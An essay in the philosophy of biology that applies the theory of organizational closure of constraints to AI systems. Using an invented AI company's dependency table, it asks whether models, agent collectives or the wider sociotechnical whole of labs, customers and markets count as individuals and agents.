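# Whether AI systems maintain themselves only as part of a whole that includes labs, users and markets

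## The closure test and why it is applied to AI

Some philosophers and theoretical biologists hold that living things have organizational closure, meaning that an organism's parts produce and maintain one another and so maintain the whole organism. Several philosophers of biology and mind also use this property as a test. On their view, a system is an individual only if it is organized this way, and only an individual can be an agent, something whose actions are its own. The test is awkward to apply to AI systems because engineers repair them, customers and investors pay for them, and companies replace them with new versions. If the test is right, the individual that passes it may be much larger than any AI system and may include people among its parts.

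*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product that a team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built as an experiment over five months without writing any code by hand. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself), wrote the application, its tests, its documentation and the internal tools. The team estimates that this took about a tenth of the time it would have needed to write the code by hand. The product had daily users inside the company and testers outside it. It sometimes broke, and Codex wrote the repairs too.

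So the agents maintained much of the software around them, including the tests and tools they used, but not everything they needed. Lopopolo describes the division of labor as "Humans steer. Agents execute." The agents also depended on the staff who trained the model, the people who run the data centers, and the customers and investors who fund both.

Other teams of agents have needed even less help with their task, but have depended on people just as much for everything else. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. They produced 100,000 lines without active human intervention, for $20,000 in model fees. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents spent eleven days, largely on its own, writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's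 Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that people supplied a one-line statement of the goal, an occasional comment on priorities and some encouragement. People also started the run, and a company supplied the model and the machines.

In cases like these, one could draw the system's boundary around the agents, around the agents and the software they maintain, or around both plus the company, its suppliers and its customers. Closure appeals to philosophers here because it is supposed to give a boundary that does not depend on who draws it.

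### Processes and constraints

The most developed version of the idea, in Montévil and Mossio's *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015), is based on a distinction between processes and constraints. A process is a change in which something is consumed or transformed. A constraint shapes a process without being consumed by it over the time the process takes.

Their standard example is an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. *Biological Organization* (Bich 2024) describes how the enzyme binds the reacting molecules and holds them so that their reactive sites can meet, which lowers the energy needed to start the reaction. The enzyme then releases the products and returns to its earlier shape. The transformation of the molecules is the process, and the enzyme is a constraint because it comes out unchanged. It adds no matter or energy. Without it the reaction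 would still be possible in principle, but by Montévil and Mossio's account it could take centuries.

An enzyme counts as a constraint only relative to a particular reaction and the time that reaction takes. It changes while it grips the molecules, and over longer periods it decays. Similarly, the layout of blood vessels stays the same while oxygen travels from the lungs to the cells, although the body grows new vessels over longer periods. A thing can therefore be a constraint on one process and the product of another. Because enzymes decay, the cell has to make new ones, and that process needs its own constraints.

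At first glance, the vocabulary applies fairly easily to the OpenAI case. The electricity that runs through the computers and the money that pays for it are processes. The computers, the model and the code direct those flows and remain afterwards, so they look like constraints.

### Closure in a living cell

In a cell, ribosomes (molecular machines that assemble proteins) build each enzyme by following the instructions in a strand of messenger RNA. The process does not use up the ribosome or the strand, so both are constraints on the enzyme's production. Enzymes in turn help to make the ribosomes, the RNA and the membrane material, and the membrane keeps them all from drifting apart. None of these constraints makes itself. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) states that no molecule in a living cell catalyzes its own formation. Together, though, the constraints maintain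 the whole set. This is closure of constraints, or closure: each constraint in the set depends on another member for its upkeep and helps to maintain another.

A cycle of processes is not enough for closure. Montévil and Mossio deny that the water cycle is closed in their sense, because clouds and rivers do not act as constraints on one another. The ground and the sun shape the cycle, but the cycle does not maintain them. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) puts candles and tornadoes in the same class, because their processes keep one another going without necessarily any closure of constraints. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) describes the difference between such systems and closed ones as the step "from a flame to a cell".

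Machines fall short in another way. An engine constrains the burning of fuel, but driving the car does not rebuild the engine. Montévil and Mossio also note that a computer's components do not disintegrate when somebody takes it apart, whereas the parts of an organism depend on the whole for their existence. This is the intuitive case against calling any machine closed. The OpenAI experiment weakens it a little, because the agents rebuilt some of the constraints they worked under, although they rebuilt only code and no chips.

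A system is "closed" in this sense when the upkeep of its constraints forms a loop. Everyone in this tradition accepts that organisms are open to matter and energy. A cell takes in sugar and oxygen and expels waste, and it would die if it took in nothing. Montévil and Mossio also allow for external constraints, which lie outside the loop and help to maintain a closed system although the system does nothing to maintain them.

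An AI system's need for electricity is therefore no more evidence against closure than a bacterium's need for sugar is. The engineers who retrain and repair the system are a harder case. They direct this work without being used up by it, so they resemble the bacterium's ribosomes more than its sugar. If the AI systems help to maintain the engineers in return, for instance by earning the money that pays their salaries, the engineers may belong inside the loop. If not, they are external constraints, and any closed system has to be closed without them.

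### Where the idea comes from

*Closure, causal* (Mossio 2013) traces the idea back at least to Immanuel Kant, who in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790) called organisms "natural purposes", systems whose parts are reciprocally causes and effects of one another. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making, for a network of processes that produces its own components. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, in work published between 1958 and 1991, argued in Aristotle's terms that an organism gets its material causes from outside but produces all of its efficient causes, the things in it that do the making. Stuart Kauffman, starting from chemistry, defined catalytic closure (1986) as the property of a set of molecules that together catalyze the formation of every member. In 2000 he added that a cell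 spends the energy it releases on rebuilding the structures that channel the release. Montévil and Mossio placed their own account at the intersection of Rosen's and Kauffman's. Rosen had separated the makers from the materials without saying clearly which physical things the makers are, and Montévil and Mossio used the notion of a constraint to identify them.

Closure has no single agreed definition. Mossio made this point in 2013, and Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, list versions that include cyclic, operational, semantic, catalytic and metabolic closure alongside closure of constraints. They say people confuse all of these with feedback loops and recursive algorithms, and they think the confusion matters more now that AI systems show adaptive behavior and programmed autonomy. A thermostat has a feedback loop but does not build itself. An AI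 agent that checks its own output and tries again also has a feedback loop, but that alone does not make it closed.

### Three conditions of agency

Montévil and Mossio proposed closure to characterize biological organization and draw the boundary between an organism and its environment, not to define agency. The link to agency comes from related work. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde objected that the usual definitions of an agent take the agent's existence for granted. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's well-known AI textbook, for example, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Such a definition assumes a system already distinct from its environment and describes only how the two interact.

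Barandiaran and colleagues instead start by describing an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. They expect nobody to dispute this description, and they derive three conditions from it. Individuality means that the system distinguishes itself from its environment. Interactional asymmetry means that it is the source of its actions. Normativity means that it has its own norms, by which its actions can succeed or fail.

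Each condition excludes a different kind of case. A gas in a container is not an individual, because the container sets its boundaries. When a cat pulls her kitten close for warmth, the kitten is an individual and the warmth is good for it by its own standards, but the mother is the one acting. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but the person's own norms do not guide the tremor.

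The model case that meets all three is a bacterium swimming toward a higher concentration of sugar, which *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes step by step. The bacterium's metabolism keeps producing its components and the membrane around them, which makes it an individual. Because it has to keep rebuilding itself, sugar, which feeds the rebuilding, is good for it, and poisons that damage the membrane are bad for it, without anyone outside having to set that standard. The bacterium then alters its own relation to its surroundings by swimming toward the sugar and absorbing it. It steers by changing how often its flagella, the rotating filaments that propel it, switch direction.

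Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as the precondition of the other two conditions, since norms and actions must belong to something. Closure is meant to secure this individuality. The alternative they consider is to let an observer draw the boundary. An observer can call a table, a pen, a computer and a lamp a "workplace", but nothing in those objects holds them together as one. Barandiaran and colleagues think robots usually get their unity in much the same way, from the bolts and from a designer's idea of good performance. If every individual needed an observer to mark it off, each observer would need another, without end, unless some system marked itself off.

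They define such a system as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. A process that affects the network without depending on it belongs to the environment.

The regress argument proves that some individuals must define themselves, but not that every agent must. A critic can accept that bacteria define themselves and still hold that people are free to draw useful boundaries around machines. The 2009 wording is also looser than Montévil and Mossio's. It requires only a loop of processes, and a loop of constraints is one kind of such loop, so a system could pass the 2009 version and fail theirs.

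The account leaves the question open for AI for two reasons. First, Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency. They do not tie this kind of organization to metabolism, and they mention habits and patterns of brain activity as other things that might sustain themselves. Second, they grant that an agent's development may depend heavily on a community of other agents, so a model could be an individual now even though people trained it. Its need for people to keep it running may still count against it, and Barandiaran and Almendros, who apply the three conditions to ChatGPT, deny it individuality partly for that reason.

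### Four answers

If AI systems cannot keep themselves going without people and firms, and some of those people and firms depend on AI systems for their income, there are four positions to take.

- Only the sociotechnical whole is closed, that is, AI systems together with the labs, staff, users, suppliers and investors that keep them going.
- Not even that whole is closed, because companies and markets lack the tight mutual upkeep of a cell's parts, and Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, thought closure outside biology "highly unlikely".
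- An AI collective, meaning a group of interacting AI agents with the software they run in, can be closed by itself, since agents already write and repair some of that software and could take over more of their own upkeep.
- Closure is the wrong test of agency, because a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals is an agent whoever maintains it.

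## The formal test and the largest loop

The four answers differ on which loop of mutual upkeep, if any, contains AI systems. To decide between them, we need a definition precise enough to check against a list of parts and their dependencies. Montévil and Mossio build one in four steps, defining constraint, dependence, direct dependence and closure in turn. They then add a rule for cases where a small loop sits inside a larger one, and for AI companies that rule matters more than the definitions do.

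### From constraints to closure

Formally, C is a constraint on a process at a time scale τ if C changes the outcome of the process and the features of C responsible for that change stay the same over τ. The time scale reflects the pace of the process, not its total length. A bacterium may digest lactose for as long as lactose keeps arriving, but τ for the enzyme is the time the cell needs to digest a given amount.

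The heart looks like a counterexample because it seems to lose energy to the blood with every beat. Montévil and Mossio reply that the word "heart" covers both a process and a constraint. The process is the conversion of chemical energy in the heart muscle into the motion of the blood. The constraint is the heart's architecture (the arrangement of its cells, its shape and its electrical wiring), which directs the conversion and is practically the same after the beat as before. The same division works for a company, which uses up its employees' hours and its payroll while the organization that directs them is still there at the end of the month.

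The next step defines dependence, which is how an enzyme relates to the ribosomes that build it. A constraint C1 depends on a constraint C2 if C2, at a different time scale, constrains a process that produces features C1 needs for its role. Supplying matter or energy is not enough. A turbine constrains the generation of electricity, and a chip constrains what the electricity does next, but this link alone does not make the chip depend on the turbine, because generating electricity does not build or repair the chip.

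The upkeep can be slower or faster than the work it supports. For example, cells make the enzyme alkaline phosphatase fairly quickly, and the enzyme then shapes the mineralization of bone, which takes much longer. In such cases the faster process has to run steadily throughout the slower one.

C1 depends directly on C2 if, for at least one relevant feature of C1, no later process comes between C2's work and the upkeep of that feature. C1 can therefore depend on C2 directly in one respect and indirectly in another. For example, a strand of messenger RNA directly affects how many copies of a protein a cell makes. It affects the protein's shape only indirectly, because in complex cells the protein still has to mature in another compartment after the ribosome has made it. Montévil and Mossio admit that they give no theoretical justification for requiring directness. They presume that a looser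 dependence would not allow the tight coordination that organisms achieve.

In these terms, a set of constraints is closed if it meets three conditions:

1. Each member depends directly on at least one other member.
2. Each member has at least one other member that depends on it, directly or indirectly.
3. There is no way to divide the set into two closed sets.

Montévil and Mossio use "overall closure" for a set that meets the first two conditions and "strict closure" for a set that meets all three. They use "closure" alone to mean strict closure. Condition 3 stops two independent systems, such as two bacteria in separate dishes, from counting as one.

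Every closed set therefore contains a loop. Because the set is finite, a path that goes from each member to one it depends on must eventually return to a member it has already passed. Montévil and Mossio add that a closed set has to combine slow and fast upkeep. If every member's upkeep were slower than its own work, the time scales would lengthen at each step around the loop and could never return to their starting value.

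Their example is a diagram of five constraints. C4 depends on C2, C3 depends on C4, and C2 depends on C3, so these three form a closed set. C1 is outside the set because it depends on another constraint but maintains none of the others. C5 is outside because it helps to maintain another constraint but depends on none of the others. The set is closed even though it relies on C5, which is an external constraint.

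A boundary of this kind need not follow any physical surface. In *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology*, El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite (2025) give the example of a bacterium living in an animal's body. The bacterium is part of the animal's closed system only if it depends on some constraint in the animal and also helps to maintain one. Otherwise it is external. Fire can be part of a savanna ecosystem if the plants have traits that make them burn easily and the fires lead to the regrowth that the system needs. A fire that the ecosystem does nothing to control is an external constraint, however much it changes the ecosystem. By the same reasoning, a technician working inside a data center might be outside the closed system, and a customer on another continent might be inside it.

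### Why only the largest loop counts

The diagram contains a single loop because each dependent constraint in it depends on just one other. In organisms, however, many constraints depend on the cell membrane, the ribosomes or the blood vessels, so loops overlap and smaller closed sets sit inside larger ones. For example, the heart needs oxygen from the lungs, and the lungs need blood from the heart. Judged by the three conditions alone, the pair could pass for a closed system.

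Under Montévil and Mossio's rule of maximal closure, only the set that includes all the mutually dependent constraints in the available description counts as closed. They adopt this rule because biologists do not usually have a full list of those constraints for an organism. Applying closure to whatever fits an incomplete description would make parts of organisms count as closed, while requiring a complete description would exclude almost everything. By this rule, the heart and lungs are mutually dependent but not closed, and the organism is closed.

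This rule is a decision about which set to pick when several qualify, and it does not follow from the definitions. The argument for it concerns organs inside a body that biologists have only partly described. For organs, the rule gives the answer that almost everyone wants. It is less clear whether it suits a company that contains AI agents, because people disagree about the answer there from the start. The rule also makes every verdict provisional, since a newly discovered dependence can enlarge the largest set, and a system that counted as closed under the old description then becomes part of the larger set.

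Without some limit, the rule would also imply that most organisms are not closed. Two species that keep each other alive form a larger set, and only that set would be closed. Montévil and Mossio concede that this would be a serious weakness in any account based on closure, and they try to prevent it with three proposals, each for a different kind of case.

### Closed systems that depend on each other

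In a group where some people hunt and others cook, everyone depends on everyone else. Montévil and Mossio suggest that the dependence on hunting is indirect, because other processes come between hunting and the upkeep of anyone's body. Each constraint in a hunter's body depends directly on others in the same body, so the group passes conditions 1 and 2. But it divides into smaller closed sets, one per person, and so fails condition 3. Montévil and Mossio suppose that many biological interactions are indirect in this way, but leave a more detailed description to a later paper. By the same reasoning, customers would not be part of a loop with an AI lab if the lab depends on their payments only indirectly, as the group depends on hunting.

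Their next proposal covers organisms that depend on each other directly, such as two cells in a symbiosis. Only the pair is maximally closed, yet there seem to be two cells. To recover them, Montévil and Mossio choose a small volume inside one cell and count the dependencies within it between constraints that belong to the larger closed set. As they expand the volume, the count rises fast inside the first cell, levels off at its edge, and rises again inside the second. The rate of increase measures what they call the tendency to closure, and the boundaries are where that rate drops sharply. The tendency comes in degrees, and they expect it to be higher for a bacterium than for a biofilm, a mat of many bacteria, and higher for a single-celled organism such as an amoeba than for one cell of an animal.

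The procedure needs a prior guess about where the cells are, and it was only a sketch in 2015. Hernández and Vecchi (2019), in *The Interactive Construction of Biological Individuality Through Biotic Entrenchment*, tried the idea on real partnerships, including that of *Elysia chlorotica*, a sea slug that eats algae and keeps their chloroplasts, the parts that carry out photosynthesis, working in the cells of its gut. The slug can then live for several months on light. They conclude from the evidence that the slug supplies proteins the chloroplasts need to keep working. They object that Montévil and Mossio's worked example covers only the easy case, in which each cell is more densely organized than the pair. In the slug, they find that the partnership has more organization than either partner alone, and they think the case for calling the partnership closed grows stronger as the partners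 merge.

The measure can therefore favor the larger system as well as the smaller ones, so one cannot assume that the AI part of a company will be the dense part.

The remaining proposal concerns closed systems made of other closed systems, as an animal is made of cells. Montévil and Mossio argue that a single cell usually does not act as a constraint on the animal. One cell in the wall of a blood vessel has a negligible effect on blood flow, and only many cells together form the tube that directs the flow. Tissues and organs therefore belong to the animal's closed set, while individual cells mostly do not. Each cell can keep its own closure inside the animal's, and the two are separate levels of organization.

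Bich (2019), in *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems*, argues that the worry about interacting organisms comes from confusing closure with self-sufficiency. Every closed system relies on some outside conditions, so other systems can control some of its processes without ending its closure. For example, soil fungi and plant roots jointly control the surface through which they trade nutrients. In Bich's view, they form a larger integrated system, but the fungus and the plant are each still closed. This fits badly with the rule of maximal closure, which would count only the larger system. Bich offers no general criterion for when a smaller loop keeps its closure, and his cases start from organisms, which nobody doubts are closed by themselves.

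### A test case: an invented AI company

The following company and its dependencies are invented and deliberately simple, and real companies may differ. Each row lists a constraint, the process it directs, and the constraints it directly depends on.

| Constraint | What it directs | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| M, the model weights (the numbers that a lab sets by training and that determine how the model behaves) | the conversion of requests into answers and code | H, D, S |
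| H, the agent software that lets the model use tools and carry out tasks | the work of the agents | M, S |
| S, the lab's engineering organization | staff time and money | U |
| U, the customer contracts | payments to the lab | M |
| D, the data centers | electricity and computation | S, K |
| K, the capital markets | investment | nothing in the list |

The weights depend on the agent software because agents prepare the data and run the experiments for the next version. They also depend on the data centers, where training happens, and on the engineers, who design the training. The agent software depends on the model, which writes and repairs the code, and on the engineers, who decide what the software should do. The engineering organization depends on money from the contracts, which customers renew because the model works. The data centers depend on the engineers, who maintain them, and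 on investors, who pay for the equipment. The example assumes that all of these links are direct, but critics would dispute this for the links that involve money.

Each item must also count as a constraint, meaning that it stays unchanged during the process it governs. The weights stay fixed while the model answers a request, although the lab replaces them every few months. A contract stays the same through a year of payments. The list includes contracts but not revenue because revenue is a process. Constraints can be maintained by slower or faster processes. Training a model that answers in seconds takes months, while a year-long contract depends on answers that take seconds each, so the model has to work reliably all year.

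Now leave out K and check the other five. M depends on H, H on M, S on U, U on M and D on S, so each depends directly on another member. Each also has another member that depends on it: H depends on M, S depends on U, and M depends on H, S and D. That leaves the question of whether the five divide into two closed sets. There are four loops among them:

```
M -> H -> M
M -> S -> U -> M
M -> H -> S -> U -> M
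M -> D -> S -> U -> M
```

The arrows mean "depends on". Every loop passes through M. Two separate closed sets would each have to contain a loop, and therefore M, which is impossible, so the five form a closed set. K depends on nothing in the list, so it fails condition 1 and is an external constraint, like C5 in the diagram.

But M and H also pass by themselves. Each depends directly on the other, and a closed set needs at least two members, so the pair cannot be split into two closed sets. Five sets meet the three conditions: M and H; M, S and U; M, H, S and U; M, D, S and U; and all five together. The definitions alone therefore allow an individual made only of AI systems and their software. The rule of maximal closure excludes it and leaves only a closed system that includes the engineering organization, the contracts and the data centers.

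In the invented company, M and H do more than exchange signals. The agents rewrite the software, and the software helps to produce the next set of weights, so each contributes to the other's existence. This matters because Bich, in *Systems and Organizations*, gives signals exchanged in a computer network as an example of a circle that is not closure in the relevant sense, since something outside the network specifies all the constraints that make the exchange possible. The same objection would apply to a model that only exchanged messages with its software.

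### Changing one dependency at a time

Suppose a sponsor with other income replaces the customers and pays whether or not the model is any good, so that U no longer depends on M. Every loop that included S ran through U and back to M, so all of those loops break, and only M and H remain closed. The AI systems still depend on people as much as before, but the people who pay no longer depend on the AI.

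Hernández and Vecchi describe a natural case with the same structure. *Prochlorococcus*, a very common marine bacterium, has lost the genes that would protect it from hydrogen peroxide in seawater, and in a pure culture the peroxide can kill it within hours. It survives because other microbes remove the peroxide. Those microbes do not need *Prochlorococcus*, which is partly why Hernández and Vecchi deny that the partnership is closed. They treat each organism as closed on its own, even though *Prochlorococcus* would die without the other microbes.

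Next, suppose we restore the customers and K comes to depend on U, for instance because so many banks and pension funds hold AI investments that the markets would stop working normally if the contracts lapsed. K then depends on U, U on M, M on D, and D on K, so the capital markets join the closed set, which grows to six members. The boundary has moved because of a dependence that developed in the financial system, without any change to the AI systems or the company.

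Finally, suppose that engineers at the original company write all of the agent software by hand, so H no longer depends on M. The AI-only loop disappears. The five are still closed, since H depends on S and M depends on H. The smaller closed sets that remain all contain S and U, so the smallest individual one could propose in this company already includes people and contracts, whether or not one accepts the rule of maximal closure. Lopopolo describes agents that wrote and repaired their own tools, which is a step away from this arrangement.

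The whole depends on some links more than others. If M lost only its direct dependence on S, so that no engineer worked on training, the closed set would stay the same, because M would still depend on the engineers through its software and data centers. But every loop that includes people contains the links from S to U and from U to M, so cutting either one reduces the closed set to M and H.

People and firms fall inside the closed set only if they depend on the AI in return. A list of everything that AI systems need from people does not by itself rule out a small closed system made up only of AI. In the original company, the rule of maximal closure makes the company, rather than the AI pair, the individual. Someone who rejects that rule can accept every row of the table and still call M and H an individual.

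Montévil and Mossio's methods for recognising smaller systems within a larger one do little to set the AI pair apart in this example. Model weights exist as copies in many places, so expanding a volume of space is a poor way to find their boundary. One can still add the constraints one at a time and count the new dependencies. Starting from M, adding H brings two, and S, U and D then bring two more each. K brings none because it is not part of the closed set. The count stops rising at the edge of the company and shows no boundary around M and H. A finer list might give a different result. A real codebase has thousands of parts that agents maintain, and counting them separately would add many more dependencies on the AI side.

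El-Hani and colleagues suggest a different measure, the ratio of the constraints inside a closed system to those that only connect it to other systems. A higher ratio means a less open system and a stronger individual. For the five-member company the ratio is five to one, since only K lies outside. For M and H it is two to three, because S and D help to maintain the pair and U depends on it. El-Hani and colleagues say the idea needs more work, and the numbers depend heavily on how one lists the constraints.

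The argument about cells and animals also does not apply to M. A single cell keeps its own closure because its effect on the animal is negligible, whereas the whole company depends on M. The argument does apply to most of the people, because each engineer is a living organism and a company usually survives the departure of any one of them. So including the engineering organization in a larger closed system does not mean that the engineers stop being individuals. Bich might also allow the AI pair to keep its closure inside the company, if we accept that the pair is closed to begin with.

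### Loose ends in the definition

The claim that only mutual dependence brings people inside needs a qualification, because condition 3 is weaker than it looks. The sponsor who does not need the AI could be a foundation whose staff and endowment rules maintain each other. There would then be two loops, one inside the foundation and one between M and H, with a one-way path from the foundation through the engineers and data centers to the AI. Every constraint along the way would depend on another and have another that depends on it. The set would not divide into two closed sets either, because the engineers and data centers depend on the foundation's side while only the AI's side ultimately depends on them, so they cannot belong to either half. Read literally, the definition therefore counts the foundation and the AI as one closed system, although the foundation needs nothing from the AI.

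Brown and Vittadello prove in *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* that, in general, a network can meet conditions 1 and 2 if it consists of loops and one-way paths between them. Their own version of strict closure excludes such networks by requiring that no smaller part of the network be closed. But only a single loop can satisfy that requirement, so it would also rule out the five-member company, and any organism with overlapping loops, as a closed whole. Montévil and Mossio's surrounding text is clearer than their formula. They write throughout of mutual dependence, and the rule of maximal closure covers "all mutually dependent constraints". On that reading, each member must lie on a chain of dependence that leads to every other member and back, which excludes the foundation.

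A harder problem is that the result can depend on how one groups the parts. Suppose that customers' payments all go to the shareholders while a sponsor's grant pays the engineers. If one lists the customer contracts and the grant separately, the contracts depend on M but maintain nothing, and the grant maintains S but depends on nothing, so no loop runs through S. If one groups them as "income contracts", that single item depends on M and maintains S, and the company appears to be closed. In the same paper, Brown and Vittadello find this effect in a small chemical network, which has no loop if one treats its three reactions separately but has one if two of them count as a single process.

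They think this is an advantage, because one can learn about the system by comparing the descriptions, and they point out that each dependence in a description is still a checkable claim. It is a drawback for philosophers who turned to closure because they wanted a boundary that does not depend on who draws it. In the grant example, the finer description is plainly better, since the two sources of money are separate. But neither definition includes a rule for when to stop dividing.

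The length of the period also matters. Over a single afternoon the agents may repair H many times while nobody touches the weights, the data centers or the payroll. H depends on M during those hours, but nothing maintains M, so there is no loop. Montévil and Mossio require a period long enough to include the upkeep of every constraint, which for a mammal means a large part of its life. For the invented company it would mean at least the time between training runs, and probably the years it takes to replace the hardware.

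These difficulties suggest testing a claim of closure in several ways instead of relying on one diagram. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes a procedure for doing this in living systems. An investigator states the period, scale and proposed boundary in advance, separates the constraints from the faster processes, and then disturbs the parts to see whether the system can regenerate them. The investigator repeats this with other groupings and periods, and reports the strength of the evidence on each point instead of a yes or no. The evidence is weaker if the system doesn't need the supposed constraint or can't rebuild it, or if the experimenter or a host supplies it. For M and H, the obvious experiment is to delete the agent software and see who restores it. If an engineer has to restore the last working copy before the model can do anything, a host has supplied the constraint, and the claim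 that the pair maintains itself is weaker than the table suggests.

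## The case that only the whole is closed

When an engineer has to restore the software an AI system runs on, one can say either that the AI system failed to maintain itself or that the engineer is part of a larger system that did. The second reading is much older than AI, and it leads to the view that only the whole is closed.

In Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, a country destroys most of its machines after a scholar warns that they are evolving and will replace people. He considers the objection that machines cannot reproduce because people have to build them. He replies that red clover cannot reproduce without bumblebees either, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system: "The humble bee is a part of the reproductive system of the clover." By the same reasoning, people are part of the reproductive system of machines. He also claims that people depend on machines,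 and expects that they would die out in six weeks if they lost every tool and garment and the knowledge of how to make more.

The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan repeated the comparison in *Understanding Media* (1964). He called people "the sex organs of the machine world, as the bee of the plant world", and added that machines give them wealth in return.

The comparison with the bee is incomplete as an argument about closure. A clover plant that no bee visits makes no seed but goes on living, so the bee helps produce the next plant but doesn't maintain this one. Engineers both design the next AI model and keep the current one running, so they have a better claim than the bee to be part of the system. McLuhan's remark about wealth also matters, because closure requires each side to maintain the other, and money is the most obvious thing people get from machines in return.

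Another writer in Butler's novel accepts the same dependence but reverses the description, calling machines "extra-corporeal limbs" of people. Both descriptions are compatible with the closure test, because no member of a closed set owns the rest.

### What a language model lacks

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that ChatGPT and similar language models fail the conditions of individuality and normativity, and partly fail the condition of interactional asymmetry.

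The model does not meet the individuality condition because it is not the product of its own activity. Engineers produce it by training and usually keep its weights fixed while people use it, so a conversation usually leaves no trace in the model. The only record is the text, which the software feeds back into the model at each step. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on written notes. They also find it hard to say whether the individual would be the text being processed, the operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

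The point about traces holds for the weights during use, but less well over a longer period. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 chains of reasoning from a large model to train smaller ones, so one model's activity shaped others. This dependence runs one way, and would become a loop only if the later models also helped to maintain or replace the earlier one, as M and H do in the invented company.

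Their argument about normativity is based on what happens after a failure. A bacterium that keeps swimming the wrong way starves, but a model that answers badly is in no danger of falling apart. Its standards come from people, mainly through a loss function, a number that measures how far an output is from the target and that training is designed to reduce. Barandiaran and Almendros call the model's behavior "purpose-structured" because it comes from texts that people wrote for purposes, and "purpose-bounded" because further training keeps it within limits that people accept. They deny that the model has a purpose of its own.

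They also cite behavior as evidence, writing that models can find their own errors when someone asks but never notice them otherwise. This is outdated, since current models often check and revise their work before they answer, and Lopopolo's agents wrote and ran tests on their own code. The argument from survival does not need this evidence, because an agent can correct its errors even if its existence does not depend on doing so.

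Interactional asymmetry is the condition that models come closest to meeting. A model does nothing until a prompt arrives, and its output follows from the prompt and the weights, with some randomness. But each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so it can influence its own later output. Software that adds memory, planning, tools and other agents increases this effect. Barandiaran and Almendros say that models can partly escape their reactive nature "by rewriting the landscape they roll through". The agents that wrote a C compiler went far beyond their first instructions, so this part of the case against models has weakened. The other two parts do not depend on how long or how well an agent works.

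Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, makes a similar argument from biology. In his view, an organism's first goal is to go on existing, and it has that goal because it manufactures itself, not because anyone assigned it. An algorithm gets its goals from a programmer or a company, so it "always acts on behalf of an agent, or it does not act at all".

### Which people are part of the model

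Barandiaran and Almendros then ask what language models are, if they are not agents, and their answer includes people. They estimate that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was trained on the equivalent of about two million books. Workers, many of them badly paid, sort the data and rate the outputs. The computers need a great deal of energy, and supply chains extract the materials to build them. They conclude that models rest on human and planetary life "at a constitutive level", meaning that people and ecosystems are part of what makes a model what it is, and not only the background in which it operates.

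Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that AI depends on libraries, the Web, tens of thousands of human coders and a growing population of users. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

This is a claim about what goes into a model, and it does not show that anything is closed. The closure test sorts the same contributors quite differently:

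- The authors of the training text mostly get nothing back that maintains them or their writing. Many of them are dead. Their texts are external constraints on training.
- The workers who rate outputs receive wages from the labs, so their agencies or teams may be inside a loop.
- The power plants belong to the loop only if their own upkeep depends on the AI companies.
- The forests, rivers and climate that support the whole arrangement are external, unless the AI companies do something to maintain them.

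The whole that Barandiaran and Almendros describe is therefore larger than any closed set that contains the model. They do not argue that the whole or any such set is closed. They write in a note to a table that hybrids of machines and individuals can become individuals, but they do not develop the idea or apply it to the companies and supply chains. Their account of joint agency concerns one person at a keyboard who accepts a model's suggestions as her own words. They call this "midtended" agency, which falls between intending something and extending one's mind with a tool, and the agent is still the person.

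### The argument for moving the boundary

The next step is to argue that the whole meets each condition the model fails. The weights don't repair or replace themselves, but the company restores lost copies and trains successors. The standards for the model's success come from the company rather than the model. A company that trains its models badly loses customers and may go bankrupt, so the whole has something at stake in the model's success. Many of the prompts come from customers whose contracts are part of the same whole. On this view, Barandiaran and Almendros applied the conditions to the equivalent of an organ. A heart would also fail the three conditions, but nobody concludes from this that the animal is not an agent.

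Put as an argument, it runs:

1. Only an individual can be an agent, and only a closed system is an individual.
2. AI systems depend directly on people and firms for their upkeep.
3. Those people and firms depend on AI systems for theirs.
4. These dependences join into a closed set, the sociotechnical whole, and no larger closed set contains it.
5. When one closed set lies inside another, only the largest counts as closed.
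6. Therefore no AI system or AI collective inside the whole is closed, an individual or an agent. If anything that includes the AI systems is an agent, it is the whole.

Discussions of AI focus mostly on premise 2, but it contributes little to the argument. *Prochlorococcus* cannot survive in the sea without other microbes, but it can still be closed by itself because they do not need it. Premise 3 brings people inside the boundary, and premise 5, the rule of maximal closure, excludes a smaller loop such as M and H.

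The argument would not need premise 5 if AI systems and their software formed no loop of their own, as when engineers wrote all of the invented company's agent software by hand. It relies more on that premise as the agents write more of their own software.

Those who think that not even the whole is closed reject premise 4, because they think money, contracts and markets do not maintain people and firms tightly enough. They can draw on an older dispute about social autopoiesis, the idea that societies produce themselves as cells do. Those who think AI collectives can be closed reject premise 5, or hold that premise 2 is true only for now. If AI systems took over all of their own upkeep while people still needed them, people would depend on the AI systems without helping to maintain them. Those who think closure is the wrong test reject premise 1, and they can accept everything else as a fair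 description of who maintains whom.

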